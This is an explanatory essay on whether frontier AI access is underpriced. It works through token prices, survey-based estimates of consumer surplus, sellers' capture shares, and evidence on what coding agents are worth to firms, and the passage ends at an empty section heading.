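# Consumer surplus and the underpricing of frontier AI access

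## What does it mean to say that AI access is underpriced?

Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop these models at great expense and sell access both to people who use a chat window and to companies whose software sends requests automatically. A user may pay a few cents for work that would otherwise take an afternoon, so people sometimes describe access as underpriced.

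"Underpriced" can mean that the price of AI access is below what access is worth to users, below the price that would maximize the seller's profit, or below the cost of providing it. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

### How companies sell access

Many people use AI models through a free tier, which limits how much they can use and which models they can choose. Anthropic gives free users its mid-range model, Sonnet, and its small model, Haiku, but not the stronger Opus and Fable. Google runs its free tier on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in its current family, according to *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026), a running record of model prices by a software developer. So free users of these two services mostly don't get the frontier model.

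A subscription buys a larger allowance for a fixed monthly price, so subscribers pay nothing extra for another question until they reach their limit. In January 2026, OpenAI offered American users ChatGPT Go at $8 a month and Plus at $20. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* now lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 for its heaviest users. OpenAI charges companies $20 to $25 a month for each standard seat and $100 to $125 for each premium one. The more expensive plans mostly add more usage. Anthropic's Max plan allows five times the weekly use of its Pro plan, and Ultra allows ten times.

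Developers mostly buy API access. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. Sellers of AI access charge for API use by the token, a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English, so 75 words make roughly 100 tokens. Sellers charge one rate for input, the text a model reads, and a higher one for output, the text it writes. Rereading text the model has already processed, known as a cache read, costs far less. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and users pay for those tokens as output even though they don't see them in the answer.

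The list prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from Willison's record and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The Gemini price applies from 1 December 2026, and the prices of the two small models are for shorter prompts.

| Model | Seller | Input | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
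| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Suppose a lawyer's software sends Claude Fable 5.2 a 3,000-word contract, or about 4,000 tokens. Reading it costs 3.2 cents. If the model writes 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 300-word summary, the output costs another 9.6 cents, for a total of about 13 cents. To answer a follow-up question, the model would reread the contract from the cache for less than a tenth of a cent.

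Models with the same price per token can have different prices per task, because they use very different numbers of tokens to do the same work. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same list prices for input and output, but running one standard set of tests cost $13,129 with Fable and $5,324 with Astra, according to figures Willison takes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

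### What users gain

A buyer's willingness to pay is the most they would give for a good. Consumer surplus is that amount minus the price they actually pay. If the lawyer would have paid $5 for the summary but paid only 13 cents, the surplus is $4.87. The consumer surplus of a market is the sum of these surpluses across all buyers.

Researchers often estimate the same quantity by asking instead about willingness to accept, the least a person would take to give up a good they already have. In *What is generative AI worth?*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab asks people whether they would go without all AI tools for a month in exchange for $10, $100 or $200. Someone who gives up a paid service also stops paying for it. The Lab assumes that respondents take this saving into account, so it treats their answers as surplus, with the price already subtracted.

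The capture share is sellers' revenue divided by the sum of revenue and consumer surplus. For the contract summary, it is 13 cents out of $5, or under 3 percent.

It is normal for a good to be priced below its value to buyers. Some buyers want a good more than others do, so when a seller charges everyone the same price, each buyer who would have paid more keeps a surplus. The Stanford group asks its question about coffee as well as chatbots, and notes that such gaps appear throughout the economy, though they can be especially large for free and cheap digital goods. Its estimate that American users of generative AI had a consumer surplus of $183 billion in July 2026 is good evidence that the price is below value, but it does not show whether the sellers have made a mistake or are losing money.

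### A seller with one price

Suppose the demand for access is p = 100 − q, where p is the price and q is the number of units sold. If a hundred potential buyers are ranked by how much they would pay, the first would pay almost 100, the fiftieth 50 and the last nothing. Suppose also that the serving cost, which is the cost of running a finished model for users, is 20 per unit.

A seller without rivals earns a profit of (p − 20) × q, or (80 − q) × q in terms of q alone. Profit is largest at q = 40, where the price is 60 and the profit is 40 × 40 = 1,600. At a price of 50 or 70, it would be 1,500. The forty buyers each gain between nothing and almost 40, or 20 on average, so their surplus is 800. Another forty people go without access because they value it at less than 60, though at more than the 20 it costs to serve them, so a further 800 of possible surplus is lost.

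If many sellers instead offer the same model, they undercut one another until the price reaches 20. Eighty people buy, and users get the entire surplus of 3,200. The lone seller captured 1,600, so even a company without competitors captures only half of the surplus its product could create if it must charge everyone the same price.

The capture share differs because it counts revenue rather than profit. At a price of 60, revenue is 2,400 and the capture share is 75 percent. At a price of 20, the capture share is still 33 percent, although the sellers earn no profit.

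Price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity bought when the price changes by one percent, links this example to data. A one percent price rise reduces sales by 1.5 percent at a price of 60, but by only 0.25 percent at 20. For any seller that charges a single price, profit is highest where the margin over serving cost, as a fraction of the price, equals one divided by the elasticity (ignoring its minus sign). In the example, this holds at a price of 60, where the margin is 40/60, or 1/1.5. If a one percent price rise would reduce a seller's sales by less than one percent, revenue would rise and serving costs would fall, so the current price is too low to maximize profit.

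The capture share is no substitute for that test. Suppose we replace the straight demand line with a curve that has an elasticity of 1.5 at every price, with a few buyers who would pay enormous sums. The lone seller still charges 60 and, if the curve passes through the same point, still sells 40 units. The users' surplus rises from 800 to 4,800, and the capture share drops from 75 percent to 33. The share drops because a few people value the product very highly, even though the seller charges the same price. AI may well be such a product. The Stanford group finds a large gap between the average and the median user's valuation, and infers that a small number of users get outsized value.

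### Serving cost and full cost

The example has so far left out the cost of developing the model. Suppose development costs 1,000, spent before the first sale. At a price of 20, each sale covers only its own serving cost, so the seller loses 1,000 however many customers it has. To break even, the seller has to charge about 35.5, the full cost per unit: 20 for serving and 15.5 for that unit's share of development. Users then keep about 2,080 of the 3,200.

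*How should AI be priced?* (2026), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, gives the standard result that the efficient price of a token equals the cost of processing one more. This is right for a model that already exists, because any higher price turns away people who would pay more than it costs to serve them, but it leaves open who pays to build the model.

If development costs 2,000, no single price can recover it. The most profitable price is still 60, at which the seller loses 400. Yet the model could create 3,200 of surplus, so it is worth building. The seller could instead charge different buyers different amounts. This suits tokens because buyers use them immediately and cannot resell them, as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market, points out. But the seller does not know what each buyer's tasks are worth. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann,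 Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) derives the most profitable menu under this constraint. In its pricing model, buyers commit to a budget of their choice and spend it on tokens priced at marginal cost. An additional token can then cost the user no more than it costs the seller, while the commitment helps pay for development.

The gap between serving cost and full cost is wide. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on computing to serve its users, so it earned about $1.67 for each dollar of serving cost. But its total expenses were $9.7 billion, including another $4.1 billion for research and training computing, so revenue covered less than half of the full cost. These estimates rest on press reports and a year-end projection. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, provide firmer figures because they had to publish their accounts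 when they went public in January 2026. Their gaps are even wider. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million, serving costs of $38 million and total expenses of $314 million.

Once a model has been developed, its development cost is sunk and doesn't affect the best price to charge for it. The lone seller's best price is 60 whether the model cost 1,000 or 2,000 to develop. But a lab has to keep paying for new models, and customers move to the newest one quickly, so each generation has only a short time to earn back its cost. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026), an analysis of the company's share prospectus, reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models released in the six months before September.

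### How the three claims come apart

The same example, with a few prices and development costs, produces most of the possible combinations.

| Price | Development cost | Users' surplus | Seller's profit | Below the profit-maximising price? | Below full cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,000 | 800 | 600 | No | No |
| 40 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 200 | Yes | No |
| 60 | 2,000 | 800 | −400 | No | Yes |
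| 20 | 1,000 | 3,200 | −1,000 | Yes | Yes |

The price is below value in every row because users have some surplus. To remove that surplus, the seller would have to charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay. The seller would then earn 3,200 before development costs, and would lose 800 if the model had cost 4,000 to develop. Access would be priced below cost but not below value, and the seller could not earn more by raising prices. The only impossible combination is a price that covers serving cost, that the seller could profitably raise, and that leaves no user with surplus.

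Whether a price is below the profit-maximising level depends on whose profit we consider and over what period. If a rival offers an equally good model at 35, a seller maximises its own profit by charging just under 35, even though a lone seller would charge 60. That price is still too low to maximise the industry's joint profit. Over a longer period, a price that reduces profit this year may win customers who bring in more later.

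The TSE article suggests that the labs are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. Its evidence is that developers pay a flat rate per token, whereas a profit-maximizing seller in the underlying model would use committed budgets or similar schemes. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the form of the price rather than its level, and strong competition might produce the same form. Also, not all large customers pay a flat rate, because Anthropic's negotiated enterprise contracts include incentives for committed spending.

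A company may also have aims besides profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. This legal form allows Anthropic to charge less than the most profitable price, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic does so.

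Whether a price is below full cost depends on which costs are counted and over what period. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, after paying to train new models. In the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra, which cites the prospectus, revenue grew by about 47 percent but the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Excluding the shares it gave its staff and its non-cash gifts to charity, its margin that quarter was 15 percent.

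## How much do people say AI chatbots are worth to them?

Most chatbot users pay nothing, so researchers have to ask them what the service is worth because sales figures cannot show it. The main evidence comes from surveys that Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis, Felix Eggers, Sophia Kazinnik and David Nguyen ran for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. They estimate that American users' surplus was $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $172 billion a year in March 2026.

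### From a yes or no to $172 billion

Each respondent accepted or rejected a single offer of money to go a month without any AI tools. The researchers drew the amount at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

Someone who refuses $50 values access at more than $50, but the exact value could be $51 or $5,000. Estimates therefore come from comparing the answers of groups who saw different offers. The March 2026 survey had 1,908 usable answers, so about 270 people saw each amount.

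The researchers then fitted a logit curve, a standard S-shaped curve for yes-or-no data, to the answers. It can be written as the share of people who refuse an offer of p dollars:

share refusing = 1 / (1 + (p/m)^β)

Here m is the median valuation, the offer that half of users would accept. The slope β sets how quickly refusals fall as offers rise.

The mean valuation is the area under this curve, which the researchers calculate by adding up the share of people who would refuse each dollar amount. They stop at $500, their highest offer, so a person who would turn down $5,000 is counted as valuing access at $500. They then multiply the mean by twelve months and by the number of users, which they take from census figures and a separate survey of AI adoption by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

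| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The paper's text gives the 2025 median as $2.27 in two places. The totals are somewhat too low because they count users only up to age 64, although the survey includes older people.

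Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion comes from higher valuations, $19 billion from additional users and the rest from the combined effect of the two. The growth rate is uncertain because the adoption figures and the surveys are from different months. The July 2025 total uses the adoption rate from February 2025, which was 48 percent. By August the rate was 55 percent. Using the August rate would raise the July 2025 total to $133 billion and lower the growth to March 2026 from 48 percent to 29 percent.

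The further rise to $183 billion by July 2026 came from new users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the average user's valuation fell slightly after March.

Collis and Brynjolfsson published an older estimate of $97 billion for 2024 in the *Wall Street Journal*. The economics blog post *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes their calculation, which multiplies an average valuation of $98 a month by 82 million users and by twelve months. The mean in the July 2025 survey was also $98, so the difference between $97 billion and $116 billion comes entirely from the number of users. A small survey of 502 people in December 2024 found a median of 52 cents.

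### How much depends on the $500 cap

The mean valuation in March 2026 was almost eleven times the median. If every user valued chatbots as the median user does, the total surplus would be $16 billion a year instead of $172 billion. Nearly all of the surplus therefore depends on users with very high valuations, which the survey measures least accurately.

A median of $11.48 and a mean of $124.50, with a cap of $500, are consistent with only one slope, about 0.41. The curve is so flat that multiplying the offer by ten multiplies the odds of acceptance by only 2.6. At high offers, the share of people who refuse shrinks roughly in proportion to p^−0.41, where p is the offer. That is too slow for the mean to be finite without a cap, which would require a slope above 1. The $124.50 mean therefore depends on where the researchers set the cap.

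The same curve gives these results with other caps:

| Cap per month | Mean valuation per month | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $64 | $89 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | $202 | $279 billion |
| $2,000 | $322 | $446 billion |

The researchers reasonably call their $500 cap conservative, since it ignores any value above that amount. But their curve is probably unreliable beyond the data, because it already fits badly at the top. It predicts that 17.5 percent of users would refuse $500, but only 12 percent did in the survey. If no more than 12 percent would refuse any given amount above $500, raising the cap to $1,000 would add at most $60 to the mean, bringing the total to about $255 billion.

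The estimate is also uncertain below the cap. Nearly half of the $124.50 comes from the part of the curve between $200 and $500, and the survey made no offers between those two amounts. If about 270 people saw the $500 offer, only about 33 refused it. Some of them may be freelancers who would lose more than $500 of income without these tools, and others may have clicked "no" without much thought.

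The total is almost certainly large compared with what people pay. Whether the estimate is $90 billion or $250 billion depends mostly on the cap and on the answers of a few dozen people.

### Would people act on their answers?

No respondent had to give anything up, and no one received any money. Economists worry about such questions because respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly or boastfully.

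Brynjolfsson and Collis have used stricter methods for other goods. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* describes an experiment in which each participant chose between keeping access to Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a stated sum. The researchers put the choice into effect for one in every 200 participants, and checked for 30 days that those who had given up access stayed off Facebook. In a second experiment, Dutch students named the least they would accept to lose their smartphone cameras for a month. The researchers sealed some of the students' cameras with signed tape that would break if peeled off.

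*Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) compared online choices that people did not have to carry out with choices that they did, and found that the two broadly agreed. This gives some support to the unenforced method, which is cheaper. But the comparison was for Facebook, a different sort of product, and no one has yet run the enforced version for chatbots. The Stanford paper lists a check against real behavior as future work.

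Survey answers could overstate or understate how much people value chatbots. People may refuse $200 to give up chatbots in a survey but accept it when offered real cash. They may also agree to give them up for $1 and later find that this was too little. The researchers argue that any such bias should be similar in each survey, so the change in value between surveys is more reliable than the value from any single survey.

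### Who answered, and what they were giving up

The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers matched the sample to the census by age, gender and ethnicity, but the respondents may still use AI more or less than other Americans do.

One comparison suggests that survey respondents use AI chatbots more than typical users do. In the March 2026 survey, 25.5 percent of respondents had a paid subscription. If the sample is typical of all users, about 14 percent of American adults have one. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) used credit and debit card records covering 174 million consumers and found that 2.9 percent paid for at least one of the four major AI services in April 2026. The survey also counts subscriptions paid for by employers and covers more products, but the gap is hard to explain unless respondents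 were unusually keen on AI. This matters because frequency of use is the strongest predictor of a high valuation. The median valuation is $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones.

Prolific users may also be more willing than most people to accept small sums, since they answer surveys for modest pay. That would lower the estimate.

The one-month period also makes the estimate uncertain. Users can put off some tasks for a month but not for a year, so the researchers think the payment needed for a whole year could be more than twelve times the monthly amount. It could also be less, because over a year people would find other ways to do the same work.

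Almost half of the respondents used AI for their jobs, and work use raised the median valuation by $9.10. Part of that benefit may go to employers as faster work, so adding these survey totals to separate estimates of firms' gains could count that part twice.

For pricing, the most important feature of the question is that it is about losing every AI tool at once, which is a much bigger loss than losing one brand. If ChatGPT disappeared, most of its users could switch to Gemini or Claude. In the Stanford survey, people who used several tools did not value AI more once the researchers adjusted for how often they used it, and valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Egan and colleagues likewise find that consumers care much more about having some AI service than about which company provides it. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 20.3 percent of the 69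 paying ChatGPT users surveyed said they would move to a competitor if the price rose by a quarter, and 14.5 percent said they would stop using AI tools.

The $172 billion is thus the surplus from AI chatbots as a whole. A single company without competitors could charge for a good part of it, but OpenAI cannot, because its users can easily switch to Google or Anthropic.

### Asking for payment instead

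People usually ask for more money to give up a good (their willingness to accept) than they would pay to get it (their willingness to pay). One reason is that income limits what people can pay. A student with $50 to spare each month cannot pay $200 for a chatbot, but can turn down $200 to give one up. The gap is widest for goods with no close substitute, because money is a poor replacement for them. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Respondents who are unsure what a chatbot is worth may also protect themselves by asking for a lot to give it up and offering little to buy it.

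The Stanford researchers use willingness to accept because their respondents already have the tools, and economists consider it the right measure of what someone would lose. But a company can charge people only what they are willing and able to pay, so a survey of willingness to accept tends to overstate how far prices could rise.

Direct evidence on willingness to pay is scarce. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) report some from an experiment on whether people prefer AI models tailored to them. In September 2025, 530 participants from 52 countries each held four sets of conversations with four models. After each set, they stated the most they would pay, from $0 to $10, for a weekly subscription to each model.

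The researchers used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which rewards honest bids. They told participants that they would pick one model at random and compare the participant's bid for it with a cost price that the participant could not influence. If the bid was at or above the cost price, the participant would buy the subscription at the cost price. Otherwise, they would buy nothing. Suppose a subscription is worth $4 a week to someone. If they bid $2 and the cost price is $3, they miss a good deal. If they bid $6 and the cost price is $5, they pay more than the subscription is worth to them. Bidding $4 avoids both mistakes.

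The average bid was $2.96 a week and the median $2.50, or about $13 and $11 a month. Participants bid nothing in 18.2 percent of cases. Confusion raised some bids. Before bidding, participants worked out what a buyer would pay in two examples, and each correct answer was associated with bids 50 cents lower.

Most of the gap between $13 a month and the Stanford mean of $124.50 is due to the caps. A limit of $10 a week is about $43 a month, and cutting off the Stanford curve at $43 too lowers its mean to about $20. The remaining difference is in the direction that theory predicts. The medians, which the caps barely affect, are nearly the same.

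This agreement should not carry much weight. The models in PRISM-X were versions of Meta's Llama, mostly a small one, and were far weaker than frontier models. Participants could already use ChatGPT and similar services for free, and almost a third used AI models every day, so their bids reflect the added value of one more chatbot. The weaker models and the free alternatives both push the bids down. On the other hand, no participant ever had to pay. Kirk and colleagues call the bids hypothetical, and explained in the debriefing that they could not provide any subscriptions.

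### What people do with the time

A third kind of evidence comes from behavior. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) used 2021–2024 browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households. They sorted websites by whether they were used for leisure, such as streaming and social media, or for productive tasks, such as studying, job hunting or researching a purchase.

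Households that adopt ChatGPT differ from those that don't, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. The researchers instead compared households with different browsing habits in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that already spent much of their time on sites whose work a chatbot could later do were more likely to adopt it. Using this difference, the researchers estimated that time on leisure sites rose about four and a half times because of adoption, while time on productive tasks stayed the same.

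The researchers think ChatGPT made productive tasks faster. When people spend more time online, they usually use both leisure and productive sites more. Given the rise in leisure browsing, productive browsing should have almost tripled, but it hardly changed. The researchers infer that households got more done per hour, and they estimate the efficiency gain at between 76 and 176 percent.

The browsing data support the idea that households benefit, but are much weaker evidence of how much. The range of 76 to 176 percent depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire of each activity and how much ChatGPT speeds up leisure. Under other combinations of assumptions, which the researchers tried but consider less plausible, the gain falls to about 1 percent. Productive browsing did not shrink, so the added leisure time must have come from other parts of the day or from other devices, and the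 data do not include phones.

The study does not convert its results into dollars. As a rough calculation, if an hour of free time is worth $20, the survey's median valuation of $11.48 corresponds to 34 minutes saved each month, and its mean of $124.50 to a little over six hours. Both are believable for somebody who uses a chatbot most days, though six hours is a lot for an average that includes occasional users.

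### The share that sellers capture

The Stanford paper compares its $172 billion estimate of consumer surplus with consumer revenue of $14.2 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The companies' capture share is therefore 14.2 / (14.2 + 172.3), or 7.6 percent.

The revenue and surplus figures aren't directly comparable, however, because the revenue is worldwide and the surplus covers only the United States. The researchers therefore treat world revenue as an upper limit. The revenue figure is also a forecast for 2025, which the research firm Gartner published in July of that year, while the valuations date from March 2026. Gartner was forecasting "end-user spending on generative AI models", which may include spending by businesses.

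The card data from Egan and colleagues allow a closer match. If 2.9 percent of the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 pay for a service, there are about 6 million subscribers. Nearly all pay $30 a month or less. At $30 a month each, they pay about $2.2 billion a year, and the capture share is 1.2 percent. Some subscribers have plans at $100 or more, but even doubling the revenue would raise the share only to 2.4 percent.

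Collis and Brynjolfsson compare their $97 billion estimate with roughly $7 billion of revenue, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*. Both figures are for the United States in 2024, but the $7 billion covers all the generative AI products of the same four companies, so it probably includes sales to businesses.

| Consumer surplus | Sellers' revenue | Capture share |
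|---|---|---|
| $97 billion (US, 2024) | $7 billion (US, 2024) | 6.7% |
| $172 billion (US, March 2026) | $14.2 billion (world, 2025 forecast) | 7.6% |
| The same with a $200 cap: $89 billion | $14.2 billion | 13.7% |
| The same with a $1,000 cap: $279 billion | $14.2 billion | 4.8% |
| $172 billion (US, March 2026) | $2.2 billion (US consumers, April 2026) | 1.2% |

The last row matches country and date best, and is probably the most accurate for consumers. Only a very large error in the survey would change the conclusion that the capture share is small. If the real surplus were $34 billion, a fifth of the Stanford estimate, the capture share would still be only about 6 percent.

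A low share is common for new technologies. The Stanford paper cites the economist William Nordhaus, who in 2004 estimated how much of the gain from innovation goes to the innovators. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, Nordhaus found that innovators in American business kept about 2.2 percent of the total surplus over the postwar period. They start with about 7 percent, and the share shrinks over time as their advantage wears off. (The Stanford paper rounds the result to "around 3%".)

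Nordhaus's 2.2 percent counts only the extra profits that innovation brings, while the 1.2 percent in the table counts revenue, so comparing them requires subtracting the sellers' costs. Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic in 2025 imply that about 40 cents of each dollar of revenue were left after serving costs. At that rate, the $14.2 billion becomes $5.7 billion, and the share drops from 7.6 to 3.2 percent. Anthropic sells mainly to companies, so this is only a rough guide to consumer services. Subtracting research and training costs as well leaves Anthropic with a loss, so its share of the gains in 2025 was below zero by Nordhaus's measure.

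## How much is AI access worth to the firms that buy it?

Surveys of chatbot users leave out most of what the labs sell. Anthropic, which sells mainly to companies, took in about twice as much in 2025 as American consumers pay for AI subscriptions in a year. Users' answers also don't show what their employers gain. A programmer might accept $50 a month to give up her coding tool, even if her employer would then have to hire someone to make up the lost work.

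A firm's willingness to pay for AI depends on how much AI adds to its profit, before subtracting the AI bill. AI can lower the cost of work the firm already does, or let the firm produce more or better work that it can sell. Saved time adds to profit only if the firm uses it. If AI saves a salaried accountant an hour and the accountant takes a longer break, the benefit goes to the accountant rather than the firm.

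### A developer who costs $100 an hour

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, an AI model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, changing code and running tests. According to Anthropic's documentation, companies spend an average of about $13 on it per developer for each day of use. If a developer costs the company $100 an hour, saving eight minutes of the developer's time is enough to cover that expense. For 90 percent of users, the cost stays below $30 a day, which is equivalent to 18 minutes of the developer's time.

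If the agent saves an hour a day, the company gets $100 of work for $13, and the capture share is 13 percent. If it saves ten minutes a day, the capture share is 78 percent. Small errors in measuring the time saved therefore change the capture share a great deal.

OpenAI's researchers use far more. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's summary of OpenAI's figures, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A company that spent that much on agents would lose $1,600 a day even if they did our developer's whole job and saved the full $800.

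Spending on this scale is worthwhile only if the agents do work that the company would otherwise have gone without. OpenAI's agents averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. At a median of $2,400 per researcher per day, an hour of agent time costs about $53, though this estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average. The spending then breaks even if an agent produces as much in an hour as a developer does in 32 minutes.

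Agents may not reach that standard, because they often fail. In October they finished an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Our developer's time on a three-hour task is worth $300, so an agent's attempt is worth $138 on average. If the developer spends half an hour writing the instructions and checking the result, that leaves $88 for tokens. The success rate was up from 23 percent in March, though The Rundown AI points out that researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to hand over.

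OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up in exchange for three months with frontier agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. If six people with agents do as much as ten without, agents raise each person's output by two thirds. For a developer who costs $100 an hour, that is worth $533 a day, which is 41 times the $13 bill but less than a quarter of the $2,400 bill. To justify the larger bill, a researcher would have to cost $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 a year. Some researchers at frontier labs probably do cost that much. However, these estimates rest on a hypothetical trade, and the respondents don't pay for the agents.

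OpenAI also pays less than list price for its own models. If its serving costs resemble Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic in 2025, tokens listed at $2,400 cost about $1,440 to produce, which is still more than $800 a day. But if computing power is scarce, the list price may be the better measure, because OpenAI could have sold the same capacity to customers.

A lab may also spend so much because one investment in model research supports many products, as Friar (2026) argues in *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's account of its business strategy. A finding that improves a model with a billion users can be worth far more than the salary of the person who made it, and few other buyers of AI can gain that much from a single finding.

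### A company that doubled its output of code

Most of the evidence on what firms get for their money comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. It did not limit how many tokens developers could use.

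The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109 percent. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, they compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

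Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use, for a total gain of 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the doubling in output reached all developers at about the same time, so He and colleagues couldn't tell whether it came from AI, for example through better models or automated reviewers. Two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates of the gain, the lowest 14 percent, but they think those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

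Developers probably did produce more, rather than just splitting their work into smaller pieces to raise the number of pull requests, which the company had made its target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance.

By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code. If a developer works 160 hours a month at $100 an hour, the tokens add 5.4 percent to a labor cost of $16,000. The table shows the token seller's share of the gain, assuming each unit of extra output is worth as much as a unit developers would have produced without AI.

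| Increase in output due to AI | Value of extra output per month | Capture share |
|---|---|---|
| 109% (the whole increase) | $17,440 | 5% |
| 46% (main estimate) | $7,360 | 12% |
| 14% (lowest estimate) | $2,260 | 38% |
| 5.4% (break-even) | $856 | 100% |

The assumption about value is generous because companies usually start with their most valuable projects, so additional ones tend to be worth less. He and his colleagues say that their checks do not show what the added code is worth.

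The table also leaves out the cost of review. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled twice as many. On the main estimate, AI accounts for about 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests. If a colleague spends 20 minutes reviewing each of those 14, that costs another $470 per developer each month, more than half the token bill.

The company avoided part of this cost by relying less on human reviewers. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that quality did not fall in the short run. But that measure misses code that works now and becomes hard to maintain later.

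This company is also close to a best case, as the researchers note, because it was enthusiastic about AI and had a lot of new code. AI raised output by 44 percent in its newer projects, but in those started before 2022 the estimate was 12 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, though high output may also lead to heavy use. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found effects ranging from a 19 percent slowdown among experienced open-source developers to tasks finished 56 percent faster.

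### From code to finished software

A pull request earns a company nothing until the change reaches someone who wants it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured the steps after the pull request. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, which reduces the risk that developers in the comparison group were using AI privately.

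The table shows monthly activity after developers adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of a program packaged for people to use.

| Stage | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
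| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues think the gain shrinks because people still have to review, combine and launch what the AI writes. They model each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

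For a single stage that gives equal weight to code and human effort, an elasticity of 0.25 means that

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

With equal weights on code and human effort, chosen only for illustration, output is 1 when both inputs are 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Increasing it seventeenfold raises output to only 1.26, and more code can't raise it further unless people also put in more effort. The first extra tokens are therefore worth a good deal to a firm, but later ones are worth almost nothing until it finds a way to speed up the human steps. A firm can get a large average benefit from AI and still be willing to pay little for more of it.

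The researchers also checked whether more finished products appeared in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose in most of these marketplaces, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A larger share of new apps didn't attract even a modest number of users. Either the additional apps are poor, or users take time to discover good ones, and the data can't show which.

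These results may understate the gain to companies that buy AI. The study leaves out software that firms build for themselves or sell to other businesses, which is much of what they use coding agents for. It also counts each release equally, regardless of how many new features it contains.

In the GitHub data, releases rose only a fifth as much as pull requests. If that ratio held at the company that doubled its pull requests, and releases were the right measure of value, the 46 percent gain would shrink to 9 percent. The extra output would be worth about $1,470 a month per developer, and with a token bill of $856, the capture share would be 58 percent.

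### Why bills can grow faster than value

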